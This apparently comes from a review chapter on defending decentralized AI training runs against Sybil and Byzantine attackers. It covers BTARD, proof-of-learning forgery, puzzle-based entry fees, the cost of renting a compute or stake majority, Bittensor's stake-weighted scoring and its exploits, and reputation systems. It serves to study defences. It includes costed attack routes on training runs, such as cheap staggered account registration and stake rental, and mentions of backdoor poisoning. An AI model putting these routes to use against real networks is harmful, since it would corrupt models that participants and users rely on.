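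A split GPU also has a small chance of getting several identities through at once. For two identities and $T = 10$, this chance is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The attacker can keep trying, so Gorbunov and colleagues recommend making $T$ large enough for the chance to be negligible.

Validators can check only a limited number of newcomers at a time, so BTARD admits at most half as many untrusted workers as trusted ones and queues the rest. This protects the trusted workers, but an attacker can fill the queue with free keys. With 16 trusted workers, eight places for untrusted ones and two validators, the run removes about two fakes every three steps. An honest newcomer behind 1,000 fakes would wait around 1,500 steps. Every worker also has to compute an extra gradient for each fake, because they all repeat the disputed calculation.

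Finally, bans are no longer permanent, because an attacker can return under a new key by going through probation again. An identity that cheats at every step lasts about as long as the average wait between two honest checks, while probation takes $T$ such waits. With $T = 10$, the attacker does about ten steps of honest work that goes unused for each step of attack. This slows the attacker considerably, but the proofs hold only if the number of attacks is limited, and here attacks can continue forever. Gorbunov and colleagues say that their rigorous guarantees cover only Byzantine attacks and that the entry rule is a heuristic.

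They suggest choosing the probation period $T$ so that the model has time to recover between attacks. With nearly half of the workers malicious, a probation of 10% of the training time was over three times as long as the slowest recovery they observed. A probation of 1% was enough when about a fifth were malicious.

### Tests with seven malicious workers

In their main experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on 16 workers, seven of which (44%) were malicious. The malicious workers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. In some attacks they sent very large reversed or random gradients, and in others they trained on wrong labels, sent outdated gradients, or kept their gradients within the normal spread of honest ones.

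With strong clipping, one validator was enough for the model to recover from all but one of the attacks. Recovery from the remaining attack, which made small, coordinated changes within the normal spread, took two validators, or an eighth of the run's compute. The workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. The median and the original, server-based form of centered clipping failed against most attacks. When nobody attacked, BTARD with strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by only 0.6%.

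The protocol also worked for a small language model, ALBERT-large, again with seven malicious workers among 16. In a larger test with 31 malicious workers among 64, the honest workers had banned all of them after 100 to 150 steps, and the training loss soon returned to normal. Clipping added less than 4% to the time per step even during an attack. These experiments go beyond the available proof for this version of the protocol, which covers only simple, bowl-shaped problems with at most about 15% of workers malicious.

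No identity joined during any of these tests. They show that BTARD can expel a large minority of Byzantine attackers from a fixed list, but they don't cover probation, the queue or attackers who return under new keys.

### Proof-of-learning

BTARD checks work during the run. Proof-of-learning, which researchers proposed in 2021, is meant to show afterwards that someone trained a particular model. During training, the owner saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records which data was used and in what order. A checker later picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The researchers hoped that forging such a record would take at least as much computation as real training.

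Later work showed that this kind of proof can be forged with much less computation than training takes. The checker has to accept small differences, because two processors can round the same calculation differently. A forger who already has the finished model can invent earlier copies of it, then look for altered training examples that lead from each copy to the next within the permitted margin. If the checker concentrates on the intervals with the largest changes, the forger can put the false steps elsewhere.

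If proofs of compute were easy to forge in an open run, one party could earn influence for many identities without doing the work for each. BTARD prevents some forgeries because workers can't choose their own examples and the hashes must match exactly. Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about what it computed, avoids repeating the work to check it, but participants must trust the processor's manufacturer as an authority.

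### Puzzles as an entry fee

A run can also require computation unrelated to training. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) presents SyDeLP, in which every worker must attach a puzzle solution to each update. Verifiers discard updates without a valid solution and filter the rest with Multi-Krum.

The puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding processors therefore doesn't speed up the solution, but anyone can check the result quickly. The input includes the worker's key, its signed update and the hash of the latest block on a blockchain, so a worker can't solve the puzzle early or use one solution for two identities.

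SyDeLP makes the puzzle easier for workers with a good record. A worker's score goes up by one when Multi-Krum selects its update and down by one, to a minimum of zero, when it doesn't. In a run of $R$ rounds, a worker with score $\Phi$ faces a puzzle of difficulty

$$D_\Phi = D\left(\frac{R-\alpha}{R-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

where $D$ is the starting difficulty and $\alpha$ sets the size of the discount. With 100 rounds and $\alpha = 2$, a worker whose every update is accepted faces a puzzle about 37% as hard by the last round.

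Sybils can earn the same discount by sending honest updates at first. As their puzzles get easier, the attacker uses the spare time to add identities. Mosqueda González and colleagues derived the formula from this attack. An attacker that can solve $P$ full-difficulty puzzles per round can have at most $\alpha P$ identities by the end of the run. If Multi-Krum can handle 40 bad workers and $\alpha$ is 2, the attacker must be limited to 20 full-difficulty puzzles per round. The designers still have to assume this limit, as they previously had to assume $B$.

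Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP on a spam filter for text messages with 100 workers, 33 of them malicious, over 100 rounds. It stayed close to the no-attack result more often than the two defences they compared it with. But when the malicious workers trained separate models on reversed labels, all three defences failed, with F1 scores (a measure of how well the filter finds spam) near zero. Because the number of malicious workers was fixed at 33, the tests measured how well Multi-Krum filters updates, not whether the puzzles keep Sybils out. They leave the worst-case Sybil attack and the blockchain itself to future work.

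The choice of puzzle makes a large difference. Most older schemes use hash puzzles, which a graphics card can work on in thousands of places at once. Maleki and colleagues estimate that one RTX 4090 gaming card does the hashing of about 3,500 ordinary processor cores. For delay functions, they put the advantage of the fastest processor over an honest participant's at two to eight times, or about 28 times for hypothetical special-purpose chips. They prove that an attacker's active identities are limited by the processors it runs at the same time if four conditions hold:

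- each piece of work counts for only one identity in one period,
- nobody can start the work before the period begins,
- all identities have the same deadline,
- the work is sequential, and an attacker can't save time by doing it for many identities together.

If each processor can finish $k$ proofs before the deadline, an attacker with $P$ processors facing $N$ honest participants has at most this share of the active identities:

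$$\frac{Pk}{N+Pk}$$

Under hash puzzles, an attacker facing 10,000 honest participants would get 26% of the identities with one RTX 4090 and 78% with ten. Under a delay function and $k = 7$, the attacker would get 6.5% with 100 cores and 41% with 1,000.

For AI training, however, a delay function measures the wrong resource. It counts ordinary processor cores, while honest workers invest mainly in GPUs. Maleki and colleagues found cores for rent at about $0.016 an hour. If 17 honest workers each solve one puzzle per round, an attacker could match them with at most 17 equally fast cores, for about 27 cents an hour. The attacker's identities could send made-up updates without doing any training. Making the puzzle longer doesn't help much, because the honest workers would have to spend just as much time on it.

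### Charging more during an attack

Even a good puzzle makes honest workers spend compute when nobody is attacking. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) proposes a scheme called Ergo, in which each newcomer must solve a challenge whose difficulty is one plus the number of identities that joined recently, meaning within roughly the time in which one honest newcomer usually arrives. When arrivals and departures together exceed an eleventh of the membership, Ergo holds a purge, in which every member must solve a challenge of difficulty one at the same moment or leave.

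Suppose a system has 1,100 honest members, and 100 fake identities join just before one honest newcomer. The first fake does 1 unit of work to join, the second does 2, and so on up to 100, for a total of 5,050 units. The newcomer does 101 units, and its arrival triggers a purge that requires one unit from each of the 1,101 honest members. The honest side does 1,202 units altogether, less than a quarter of the attacker's total. An attacker with one eighteenth of the computing power can solve only about 65 challenges in time, so it loses at least 35 of its identities.

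In general, if the attacker spends at rate $S$ and honest members join at rate $J$, the honest members spend at a rate on the order of

$$\sqrt{SJ} + J$$

During a large attack, an attacker that uses 100 times more compute makes the honest members use only about ten times more. Under earlier schemes, which set a fixed compute requirement, the honest members' compute use could rise in proportion to the attacker's.

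Ergo keeps bad identities below one sixth of the membership if the attacker has at most one eighteenth of the computing power. At most one eighteenth of the members are bad just after a purge, and newcomers can add only about an eleventh of the membership before the next one. Robust aggregation can comfortably handle one sixth. But in a run with 17 equally powerful honest workers, an attacker with one machine like theirs already has one eighteenth of the computing power. Gupta and colleagues chose that figure to simplify the analysis and say Ergo can tolerate a larger share, but they still have to assume some limit on the attacker's share. A purge that used GPUs would also interrupt everybody's training.

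Resource burning doesn't have to waste the resource. Gupta and colleagues give the example of reCAPTCHA, which used people's answers to website tests to transcribe hundreds of millions of words from scanned books. Trusted workers in BTARD similarly prove their compute by training the model, and only the newcomers' gradients and the repeated calculations go unused.

### The price of a compute majority

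If influence follows compute, an attacker can buy it at the rental price of hardware. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to bring at least eight B200 processors. Seventeen participants with that minimum would have a total of 136, so an attacker would have to rent another 136 to control half. At a rent of $r$ dollars per processor-hour, that costs $136r$ dollars an hour. Rents differ between providers and contracts, so the table uses three assumed rates.

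| Assumed rent per B200 per hour | One hour | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $408 | $9,792 | $293,760 |
| $5 | $680 | $16,320 | $489,600 |
| $8 | $1,088 | $26,112 | $783,360 |

These sums would be large for a vandal but small for a company or a government. They cover only the cost of matching the honest workers' hardware, and an attack might still fail. A run that tests updates on clean data would reject crude sabotage from any number of machines, and extra compute gives an attacker no votes if a separate group of validators selects the updates. But a narrowly targeted attack may need far less than half of the compute.

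An attacker also doesn't need the hardware for as long as the honest workers do. Without probation, it could rent 136 processors for one day near the end of a 30-day run and pay $16,320 at the middle rate, while the honest side's hardware would cost $489,600 for the month.

A BTARD-style probation lasting 10% of the training time would make the attacker pay for three days of compute before its updates counted. The limit on untrusted workers would raise this cost, because with 17 trusted workers, only eight of the attacker's identities could start probation at once, and the other nine would have to wait until those had passed. The first group would run for six days and the second for three, at a total cost of $72,000 before the attack began. An honest newcomer would also spend $2,880 on three days of unused gradients.

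All of this assumes that each identity needs eight processors. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) studied defences in which one resource can support several identities, so that the official price per identity overstates the cost of an attack. Using published prices for phone-verified accounts, they found that it overstated the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The same error could occur in a training run that required an eight-processor server for each identity but assigned work that two processors could finish in time. Each server could then support four identities, so the attacker would need only five servers for 17 identities, or 40 processors instead of 136. At the middle rate, its hourly bill would fall from $680 to $200.

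Small runs are much cheaper to overwhelm, since the price depends on the amount of honest compute. At the $1.21 an hour that *SENTINEL* reported for a worker, an attacker could outnumber ten volunteers who each have one modest GPU for little more than $12 an hour. Such a run is most exposed at the start, when few honest workers have joined. Its founders could keep a majority by supplying enough of their own machines, but they would then pay much of the cost they hoped to share.

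Some attackers pay no rent because they use stolen computing power. As Maleki and colleagues recount in the same paper, Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof of work would not stop spam, because spammers could use large numbers of hijacked computers. A proof of work hard enough to deter them would also have burdened legitimate senders. An attacker with stolen access to a data centre would pose the same problem for a training run.

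### Who can still take part

By Douceur's argument, if a gaming card is enough for one identity, a data-centre processor ten times as fast can support ten. An honest owner of that processor who registers only once has the influence of one gaming card, while an attacker with the same processor has ten times as much. The formula at the start of this section therefore holds only if honest workers also use all their compute for identities.

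Suppose 100 volunteers each own a gaming card and ten more each own a processor ten times as fast. Together they have the compute of 200 gaming cards, but if each volunteer registers once, they have only 110 identities. An attacker with eleven of the fast processors can also register 110 identities, and so control half of all identities with about 35% of the total compute.

Requiring as much work as a fast processor can do would close this gap, but it would also exclude the 100 volunteers with gaming cards, who provide half of the honest compute. They could pool their cards under a shared key, but whoever held the key would control the pool's influence. A run could instead let volunteers register one identity for each unit of compute they have. This would openly give the most influence to whoever owns the most hardware, and people with machines too weak for a single unit would still have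 no influence.

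## Does stake weighting restore the bound?

A run can also give each identity influence in proportion to the tokens it has locked up. A key with no tokens behind it has no weight. If an attacker locks up $S_a$ tokens and the honest participants lock up $S_h$, the attacker's share of the weight is

$$\delta = \frac{S_a}{S_a + S_h}$$

however many identities it uses. Stake is also easier to measure than compute. The blockchain records every deposit, so nobody has to solve puzzles or recompute gradients to prove one. An honest owner of ten times as many tokens gets ten times the weight without registering ten times.

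Robust rules can then count tokens instead of workers. Suppose ten honest workers, whose values again range from 0.8 to 1.2, lock up 100 tokens each. An attacker locks up 300 tokens and spreads them over 20 accounts that all send −5. The ordinary median of the 30 values is −5. If each value counts once per token, the attacker controls only 300 of the 1,300 values, and the median is 1.0. The definition of $(B,\kappa)$-robustness also works with tokens in place of workers. The result may be noisier, though, because a worker with 500 tokens counts as 500 copies of one value, and errors in copies don't cancel out.

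### Rules that reward splitting

When weight is proportional to stake, splitting tokens among several identities gains nothing because the parts add up to the same total. No other rule is neutral to both splitting and merging. Let $f(s)$ be the weight of an identity with $s$ tokens. Splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged only if $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$ for all amounts $a$ and $b$. Adding one token at a time then gives $f(s) = s\,f(1)$, so weight must be proportional to stake.

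The table shows what other rules do to an owner of 100 tokens.

| Rule | Weight with one identity | Weight with 100 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithm, $\ln(1+s)$ | 4.6 | 69 |
| At most 10 tokens count per identity | 10 | 100 |
| One vote per identity | 1 | 100 |
| Square | 10,000 | 100 |

Designers usually weight votes by the square root or logarithm of stake, or cap the weight, to limit the influence of rich participants. These rules work only if rich participants keep all their tokens in one account. Weighting votes by the square of stake instead encourages participants to combine their stakes. Paying every registered account equally also encourages participants to split their stake across accounts, whatever the voting rule.

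A minimum deposit limits the gain from splitting. If every identity needs at least 10 tokens, the owner of 100 can open only ten identities, for a total square-root weight of about 32 instead of 100. But splitting still triples the owner's weight from 10, and anyone with fewer than 10 tokens has no weight.

New designs still use such rules. *FairWave* (2026), a proposed blockchain consensus protocol, includes a square-root term in the score that sets validators' rewards. A validator with the maximum stake gets 0.20 from this term. If its owner splits that stake equally between two validators, each gets 0.14, for a total of 0.28. The score also depends on conduct, including reputation, so an owner who splits has to maintain a good record under every name.

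### How Bittensor weights validators' scores

Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Lidin and colleagues ran their training, weights validators' scores by stake, but not workers' updates. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), the network had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a separate market for one AI task with up to 256 participants. Workers, whom Bittensor calls miners, do the task, and validators score them. The network pays both in newly issued tokens.

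Bittensor has a network-wide currency, TAO, which cost about $345 in March 2026, and each subnet also has its own "alpha" token. According to Bittensor's *Validating*, a validator's weight on a subnet is the amount of alpha staked to the validator plus 0.18 times the amount of TAO staked to it.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out how the network combines the scores. Each validator $i$ gives worker $j$ a score $W_{ij}$, and its scores for all workers add up to one. The software then finds the highest score for each worker that validators with enough stake support:

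$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\Big\}$$

Here $S_i$ is validator $i$'s share of the active stake, and $\kappa$ is normally 0.5. The software cuts any score above $\overline{W}_j$ down to that level, then adds up the scores, weighted by stake. Each worker's pay is proportional to its total.

Suppose two honest validators and an attacker score two workers, one honest and one belonging to the attacker.

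| Validator | Stake | Score for the honest worker | Score for the attacker's worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest validator A | 35% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Honest validator B | 25% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attacker | 40% | 0 | 1.0 |

Only the attacker, with 40% of the stake, gives its own worker 1.0, but validators with 65% of the stake give it at least 0.2, so the software cuts the 1.0 to 0.2. Validators with 60% of the stake give the honest worker at least 0.8, so the software cuts validator A's 0.9 to 0.8. The stake-weighted totals are 0.48 for the honest worker and 0.165 for the attacker's. The attacker's worker therefore gets 26% of the workers' pay, compared with 48.5% without the cuts.

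The attacker also earns less as a validator. Validators earn through "bonds", which grow when a validator backs workers whom the majority also values. By default, the excess part of a score earns no bond. If we ignore the averaging of bonds over time, the attacker in this example would receive 12% of the validators' pay despite holding 40% of the stake. Splitting its stake among forty validators would not change these figures, as long as each part was large enough to count.

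The result changes abruptly once the attacker holds more than half the stake. If the attacker has 55% and the honest validators have 25% and 20%, the attacker's score of 1.0 for its own worker has majority support and stands. Only 45% of the stake supports any score above zero for the honest worker, so the software cuts that worker's scores to zero. The attacker's worker then gets all of the workers' pay. The cuts, which Bittensor describes as protection against collusive overrating, here let the attacker erase an honest worker's score.

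An attacker can also start with less than half the stake and gradually gain a majority. Participants can stake what they earn, so a group whose share of the pay exceeds its share of the stake will gain influence. Bittensor simulated this on networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators. When validators' scores for similar workers were identical, honest participants with 60% of the stake had to provide 60% of the useful work to keep their share. When the scores had a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, the honest participants had to provide 73%. According to Bittensor's documentation, an attacker with 40% of the stake could then gain a majority by doing about 30% of the useful work.

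Raising $\kappa$ would not solve the problem, because at $\kappa = 0.6$ honest validators with less than 60% of the stake have no protection, even if their workers do all the useful work. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, lowering $\kappa$ lets smaller coalitions set the consensus. Subnet owners can't change $\kappa$ themselves.

### What a worker's account costs

Workers need no stake to register by default, so other rules have to limit how many accounts they create. Under Bittensor's *Registration burn*, a newcomer pays a nonrefundable fee. Each registration raises the next fee by 26%, and the fee then halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. By default, the fee stays between 0.0005 and 100 TAO, or 17 cents to $34,500 at the March 2026 price.

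The fee deters an attacker from registering many accounts quickly much more than from registering them slowly. If nobody else is registering and the fee starts at its minimum, fifty accounts in quick succession cost about 200 TAO, or $69,000. But three registrations raise the fee by a factor of only $1.26^3 \approx 2$, and it falls back over the next 72 minutes. An attacker that registers three accounts every 72 minutes gets fifty in about 20 hours for roughly $11. On a popular subnet, other people's registrations would keep the fee higher.

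The number of places on a subnet also limits how many accounts can take part. Bittensor's *Mining* gives a default of 256 places per subnet, shared by workers and validators. Each key can hold one place, but an owner can have many keys. When the subnet is full, a newcomer replaces the lowest earner whose protected period has ended. That period lasts 4,096 blocks by default, or nearly 14 hours.

Idle Sybils therefore tend to evict one another. An attacker who registers three accounts every 72 minutes has about 34 that are new enough to be protected from eviction. If all honest workers are earning something, each further registration evicts one of the attacker's older idle accounts. To keep more places for long, the attacker needs accounts that earn, either by doing useful work or through cooperating validators.

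The limit gives designers a known maximum for $n$, which a fully open system doesn't have. It doesn't set a lower maximum for $B$, since one party may hold most of the places. Because places are limited, each one a Sybil holds is also unavailable to honest workers.

A newer option makes idle accounts more expensive. According to Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, a subnet can lock part of the registration fee as a deposit, which the worker recovers only by earning pay. With a fee of 10 TAO and a locked share of 80%, the worker loses 2 TAO at once, and the other 8 stay locked until the worker has earned enough. Taostats' *Miner collateral* confirms that the option is live on the main network but off unless a subnet enables it.

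### Who held the stake

Protection against a dishonest minority is useful only if a majority isn't easy to assemble. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined how widely stake was spread. They collected 6.66 million daily records of stake, pay and performance for 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

Lui and Sun found that on the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one wallet holds nearly everything, averaged 0.98. The median Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the shares, was 0.089, about the same as if eleven wallets held equal stakes. Larger and older subnets were usually less concentrated.

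On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. On mid-sized subnets, it typically took 1–2% of wallets to reach that share. These percentages are hard to interpret because some subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets over the whole period, far more than the 256 places now available at any one time. One percent of 15,000 wallets is 150, while 1–2% of 256 is three to five. The figures also include workers, who may have little reason to hold stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held 66% of the stake on the median subnet.

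One person may own several wallets, so fewer people than wallets may be needed to form a majority. A validator's wallet may also hold tokens from many supporters, who could move them elsewhere if the validator misbehaved.

Lui and Sun's main proposal is to cap stakes at the 88th percentile, so that any wallet with more would be counted as having that amount. In their data, this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority to about 20% of the total. Replacing each stake with a power of it, such as its square root, or with its logarithm raised the number only two- or threefold. They also tested ways to tie pay more closely to performance.

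The calculation assumes that owners keep their existing wallets, but a cap would give large owners a strong reason to split their tokens among new ones. Suppose one owner has 600 tokens and forty others have 10 each. Capping each wallet's weight at 10 tokens cuts the large owner's share from 60% to 2.4%, but spreading the tokens evenly over sixty wallets restores it to 60%. A minimum deposit or a limited number of places could make this harder, but a cap by itself brings back the Sybil problem that proportional weight had removed.

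Bittensor introduced subnet tokens on 13 February 2025, the day after the data end, and Lui and Sun expected this to affect concentration. Holders of TAO no longer have full weight on every subnet, which may reduce the power of the richest, but an attacker can now focus on one subnet's token. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* puts the value of all subnet tokens in March 2026 at about $1.4 billion, an average of $11 million for each of the 128 subnets. The 2025 figures therefore can't show how concentrated the network is now, though the new weighting rule doesn't require tokens to be widely held.

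### What the theory takes for granted

A stake system's security also depends on the blockchain that records who owns what. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that unknown participants with unlimited identities can't reach agreement unless some scarce resource limits what each can do. Stake can serve as that resource, but only under further assumptions.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden describe a stake-based protocol that works even when the network is temporarily unreliable, provided the attacker always has less than a third of the stake. This limit has to hold after every transfer of tokens, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who buys a third or more of the stake.

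The protocol also needs every honest holder with locked tokens to stay online. If honest holders may leave and messages may be delayed for an unknown time, no protocol can reliably reach agreement, even when nobody is attacking. Those still online can't tell whether the others have left or their messages are late.

Inactivity also affects Bittensor's scores. The network stops counting the stake of a validator that has submitted no scores for about 5,000 blocks, or nearly 17 hours. If an attacker has 40% of the stake and honest validators with 25% go offline for that long, the attacker then has 53% of the counted stake (40/75) without buying more.

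Stake weighting is also vulnerable to attacks that use old keys. Someone who has sold all their tokens has little reason to protect the key that once controlled those tokens. An attacker can collect such keys and use them to write a false history of the blockchain. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every stake-based protocol is open to this attack if it uses only ordinary cryptographic tools, whose output doesn't depend on when someone runs them.

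### Renting a majority of the stake

The market value of the honest stake can greatly overstate the cost of an attack. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* explains this with an argument by the economist Eric Budish, one of its authors. An attacker that buys tokens can sell them again, so its cost is only that of tying up the money in the meantime. If the honest participants have $N$ tokens at price $C$, and the interest rate per day is $r$, matching them for $T$ days costs

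$$N\,C\,r\,T$$

With $10 million of honest stake and interest of 10% a year, an attack costs about $2,740 for one day and $82,000 for 30 days. Validators' expected earnings tend to settle at about the same level, because people add stake as long as it earns more than their money would elsewhere. A network that pays its validators little is therefore cheap to attack, even if its tokens are worth a great deal.

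This is a lower estimate, because buying so many tokens would drive up their price, a lender might demand security, and the price might collapse before the attacker could sell. But a collapse hurts honest holders as much as the attacker. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* therefore asks when a protocol can make an attack expensive for the attacker alone by confiscating its stake. It proves that this is possible against an attacker with less than two thirds of the stake if honest holders stay online and message delays have a known limit. If honest holders may go offline, no protocol can guarantee this outcome against an attacker with half the stake. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) argues that claims of security must rest on incentives and enforcement, not on the amount nominally at risk.

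An attacker may not have to own any tokens. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* cites an argument by Deb and colleagues that, without confiscation, small bribes to token holders can be enough for an attack to succeed. A holder with 1% of the stake can expect that its choice alone won't determine whether the token price falls, but it gets the bribe only if it cooperates. If enough holders reason this way, the attack succeeds and they all lose money.

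On Bittensor, holders can also delegate tokens to a validator, which keeps a commission and shares the rest of its earnings. A validator that owns 1% of the stake may therefore vote with 30% of it. Delegation gives small holders some influence, but it separates the people who would lose money from those who score. A holder can also pass some of its weight to other keys without moving the tokens. The list of validators therefore doesn't show how many people own the stake or how many control the votes.

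### A majority of stake can still be wrong

For a blockchain, it is often enough for honest participants to agree. If two valid payments arrive at once, either order may be acceptable as long as everyone adopts the same one. But a model update can be harmful even if all validators approve it. Stake weighting determines whose votes count, but validators still need a test to judge the update, and a loss check can miss a backdoor however much stake they hold.

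Cheating is also harder to prove in training. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* relies on votes for conflicting versions of the blockchain, signed by the same key, as proof of guilt. A high score for a poor update doesn't prove that a validator cheated, since the validator may have used different data or made a mistake. Bittensor's consensus documentation treats the value of workers' output as subjective. If a run prescribes the calculation exactly, a referee needs only one honest checker to settle the dispute, regardless of who holds the stake.

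The network's incentives can weaken the testing. Validators earn more when their scores agree with the stake-weighted consensus, so a lazy validator can copy the others' published scores. Bittensor acknowledges that copiers historically earned more per token than the honest validators they copied. If validators with 50% of the stake copy one that has 10%, that validator's mistakes are backed by 60% of the stake. Subnets can now keep scores encrypted for a while so that copiers see only old ones, but this helps only if the workers' ranking changes in the meantime.

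Lui and Sun's data give little reason to treat stake as a sign of quality. Workers' stake had almost no correlation with the trust scores validators gave them. Validators' stake correlated moderately with their performance scores, at about 0.45 to 0.65, but those scores measured agreement with the stake-weighted median, which large validators help to set.

Token holders have a financial reason to protect a model if its failure would lower the token's price. That reason is weaker when the damage is hidden, because a backdoor that nobody discovers doesn't lower the price, and attackers can sell their tokens afterwards without a loss. Attackers who gain enough from a corrupted model may also accept a loss on their tokens.

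Stake-weighted scoring also doesn't protect the model if a different rule determines which updates are used. In Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake chose the updates, so an attacker only needed more stake than any other validator, which could be far less than half of the total.

### Who can afford to vote

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden reject the view that a stake system is permissioned because newcomers need someone to sell them tokens. They consider the idea that a buyer couldn't find tokens on an exchange about as far-fetched as the idea that a Bitcoin miner couldn't find hardware. However, a newcomer who can find tokens may still be unable to afford them.

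Bittensor's main network ignores validators with less than roughly 1,000 TAO-equivalent in stake, and its documentation suggests that serious validation usually takes at least 20,000. At $345 per TAO, those amounts are $345,000 and $6.9 million, although delegated tokens count towards them. Each subnet also counts scores only from the validators with the most stake. The *max_validators* setting limits their number to 128 by default, or 64 in older documentation. A skilled evaluator without capital or wealthy supporters therefore has no vote.

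Even a majority of the stake doesn't control everything. The owner of a subnet has the right to validate there whatever its stake, and the Rao Foundation holds a group of keys that controls changes to the network's software. A person with a good graphics card and no tokens to stake can still pay the fee and register as a worker, but what the work earns depends on other people's stake.

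## Can strangers earn a reputation that Sybils cannot?

A run can also base influence on past conduct. In a reputation system, each identity has a score that rises when its work is good and falls when it is bad, and the score sets how much its next update or vote counts. A volunteer then needs only a good record, not tokens or a powerful machine, while an attacker who creates a thousand new identities has no record for any of them.

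The system still has to give newcomers some weight, or at least some way to earn it. It also has to handle whitewashing, in which someone drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. If new identities are free, nobody has to keep a score lower than a newcomer's.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied whitewashing with a game. Players meet in random pairs each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up each name's past actions. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers joins.

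If players can't change their names, they can all cooperate by agreeing to cheat only those who broke the rules in the previous round. A player who can change names can cheat, keep the extra point and come back as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating after any offence, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

A sturdier solution lets established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this must happen in about 58% of their meetings, according to the paper's formula. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 points in the first round, just enough to make cheating and starting again unprofitable. Newcomers later recover about half of the loss by cheating the next newcomers. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player ends up about 0.53 points short of the 10 that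 full cooperation would bring.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes and new names are free, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than treating newcomers poorly until they earn a reputation. Such a community therefore can't recover much of the lost cooperation by being kinder to newcomers.

An entry fee avoids the mistreatment but excludes poor players. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee then has to exceed 100 to outweigh the 1 point a rich player gains by cheating. A poor player won't join at that price, because an average stay is worth only 10 points.

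In a training run, the dues can be a probation like BTARD's, in which newcomers do work that the model doesn't use. But Friedman and Resnick's players have one name at a time and gain at most one point each time they cheat. An attacker in a training run can have many names at once, and may gain enough from a single successful backdoor to justify any amount of probation work.

Their remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and then signs the chosen name without seeing it, much as a signature on a sealed envelope can pass through carbon paper to the letter inside. This preserves privacy because the intermediary knows who has a name but not which one. However, it requires the kind of certifying authority that Douceur allowed as an exception.

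### Scores that depend only on the pattern of ratings

Many reputation systems let participants rate each other, then compute everyone's score from the whole network of ratings. PageRank, the method Google built its search engine on, does this with links, giving a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In such a system, an attacker can have its Sybils rate each other as highly as it likes.

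Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that all symmetric scoring functions are open to this attack. Traupman describes symmetric functions as those whose scores stay the same when someone relabels the participants. Such a function uses only the pattern of ratings, not who the participants are.

The proof works by constructing a copy of the network. Suppose Ana has the highest score in a network of 100 people, and Dan has a low one. Dan creates 100 fake identities and makes them rate each other exactly as the 100 real people do. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function has to give Ana's copy the same score as Ana. Dan controls that copy, so he has an identity that ranks as high as anyone's.

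Dan may not even need a full copy. *Incentives in online systems II* (Loiseau, 2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, under which no symmetric function can keep rankings safe from an attacker who adds just one identity. This result applies to PageRank because PageRank is symmetric.

A reputation function can avoid the theorem's limit by measuring trust from a chosen starting point, such as the participant asking for the score. The maximum-flow method treats each rating as a pipe that can carry a limited amount of trust, and scores each identity by the most trust that can flow to it from the starting point. If honest people give Dan 5 units of trust in total, no Sybil that receives trust only through him can score more than 5.

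Loiseau notes that maximum flow still doesn't protect rankings. Suppose the starting participant gives Dan 5 units and Eva 3, and Dan gives Eva another 5, which brings her score to 8. If Dan moves his rating of Eva to a Sybil that nobody trusts, her score falls to 3, below his 5. PathRank, a method that uses only the best single path of trust to each identity, prevents this too.

Neither property is enough for a training run that adds up scores across identities. A thousand Sybils behind Dan could each score 5, and a weighted average would count all of them. Some voting schemes solve this by sending everyone's votes through the network at once, so all the Sybils share a total of 5 units.

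Someone also has to choose the starting point. If each participant uses its own, participants will disagree about who is trustworthy, but a single shared model needs one set of weights. If the project picks the starting point, it becomes an authority. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, describe a trade-off in reputation systems between resisting Sybils, working without trusted parties and being general enough for different uses.

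### Connections that Sybils can't make for themselves

A trust graph records which participants know and trust each other in real life. An attacker can link its Sybils to one another freely, but an honest participant must agree to any link with a Sybil. In *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, Yu calls these links attack edges. Their number depends on how many people the attacker can win over, regardless of how many keys it generates.

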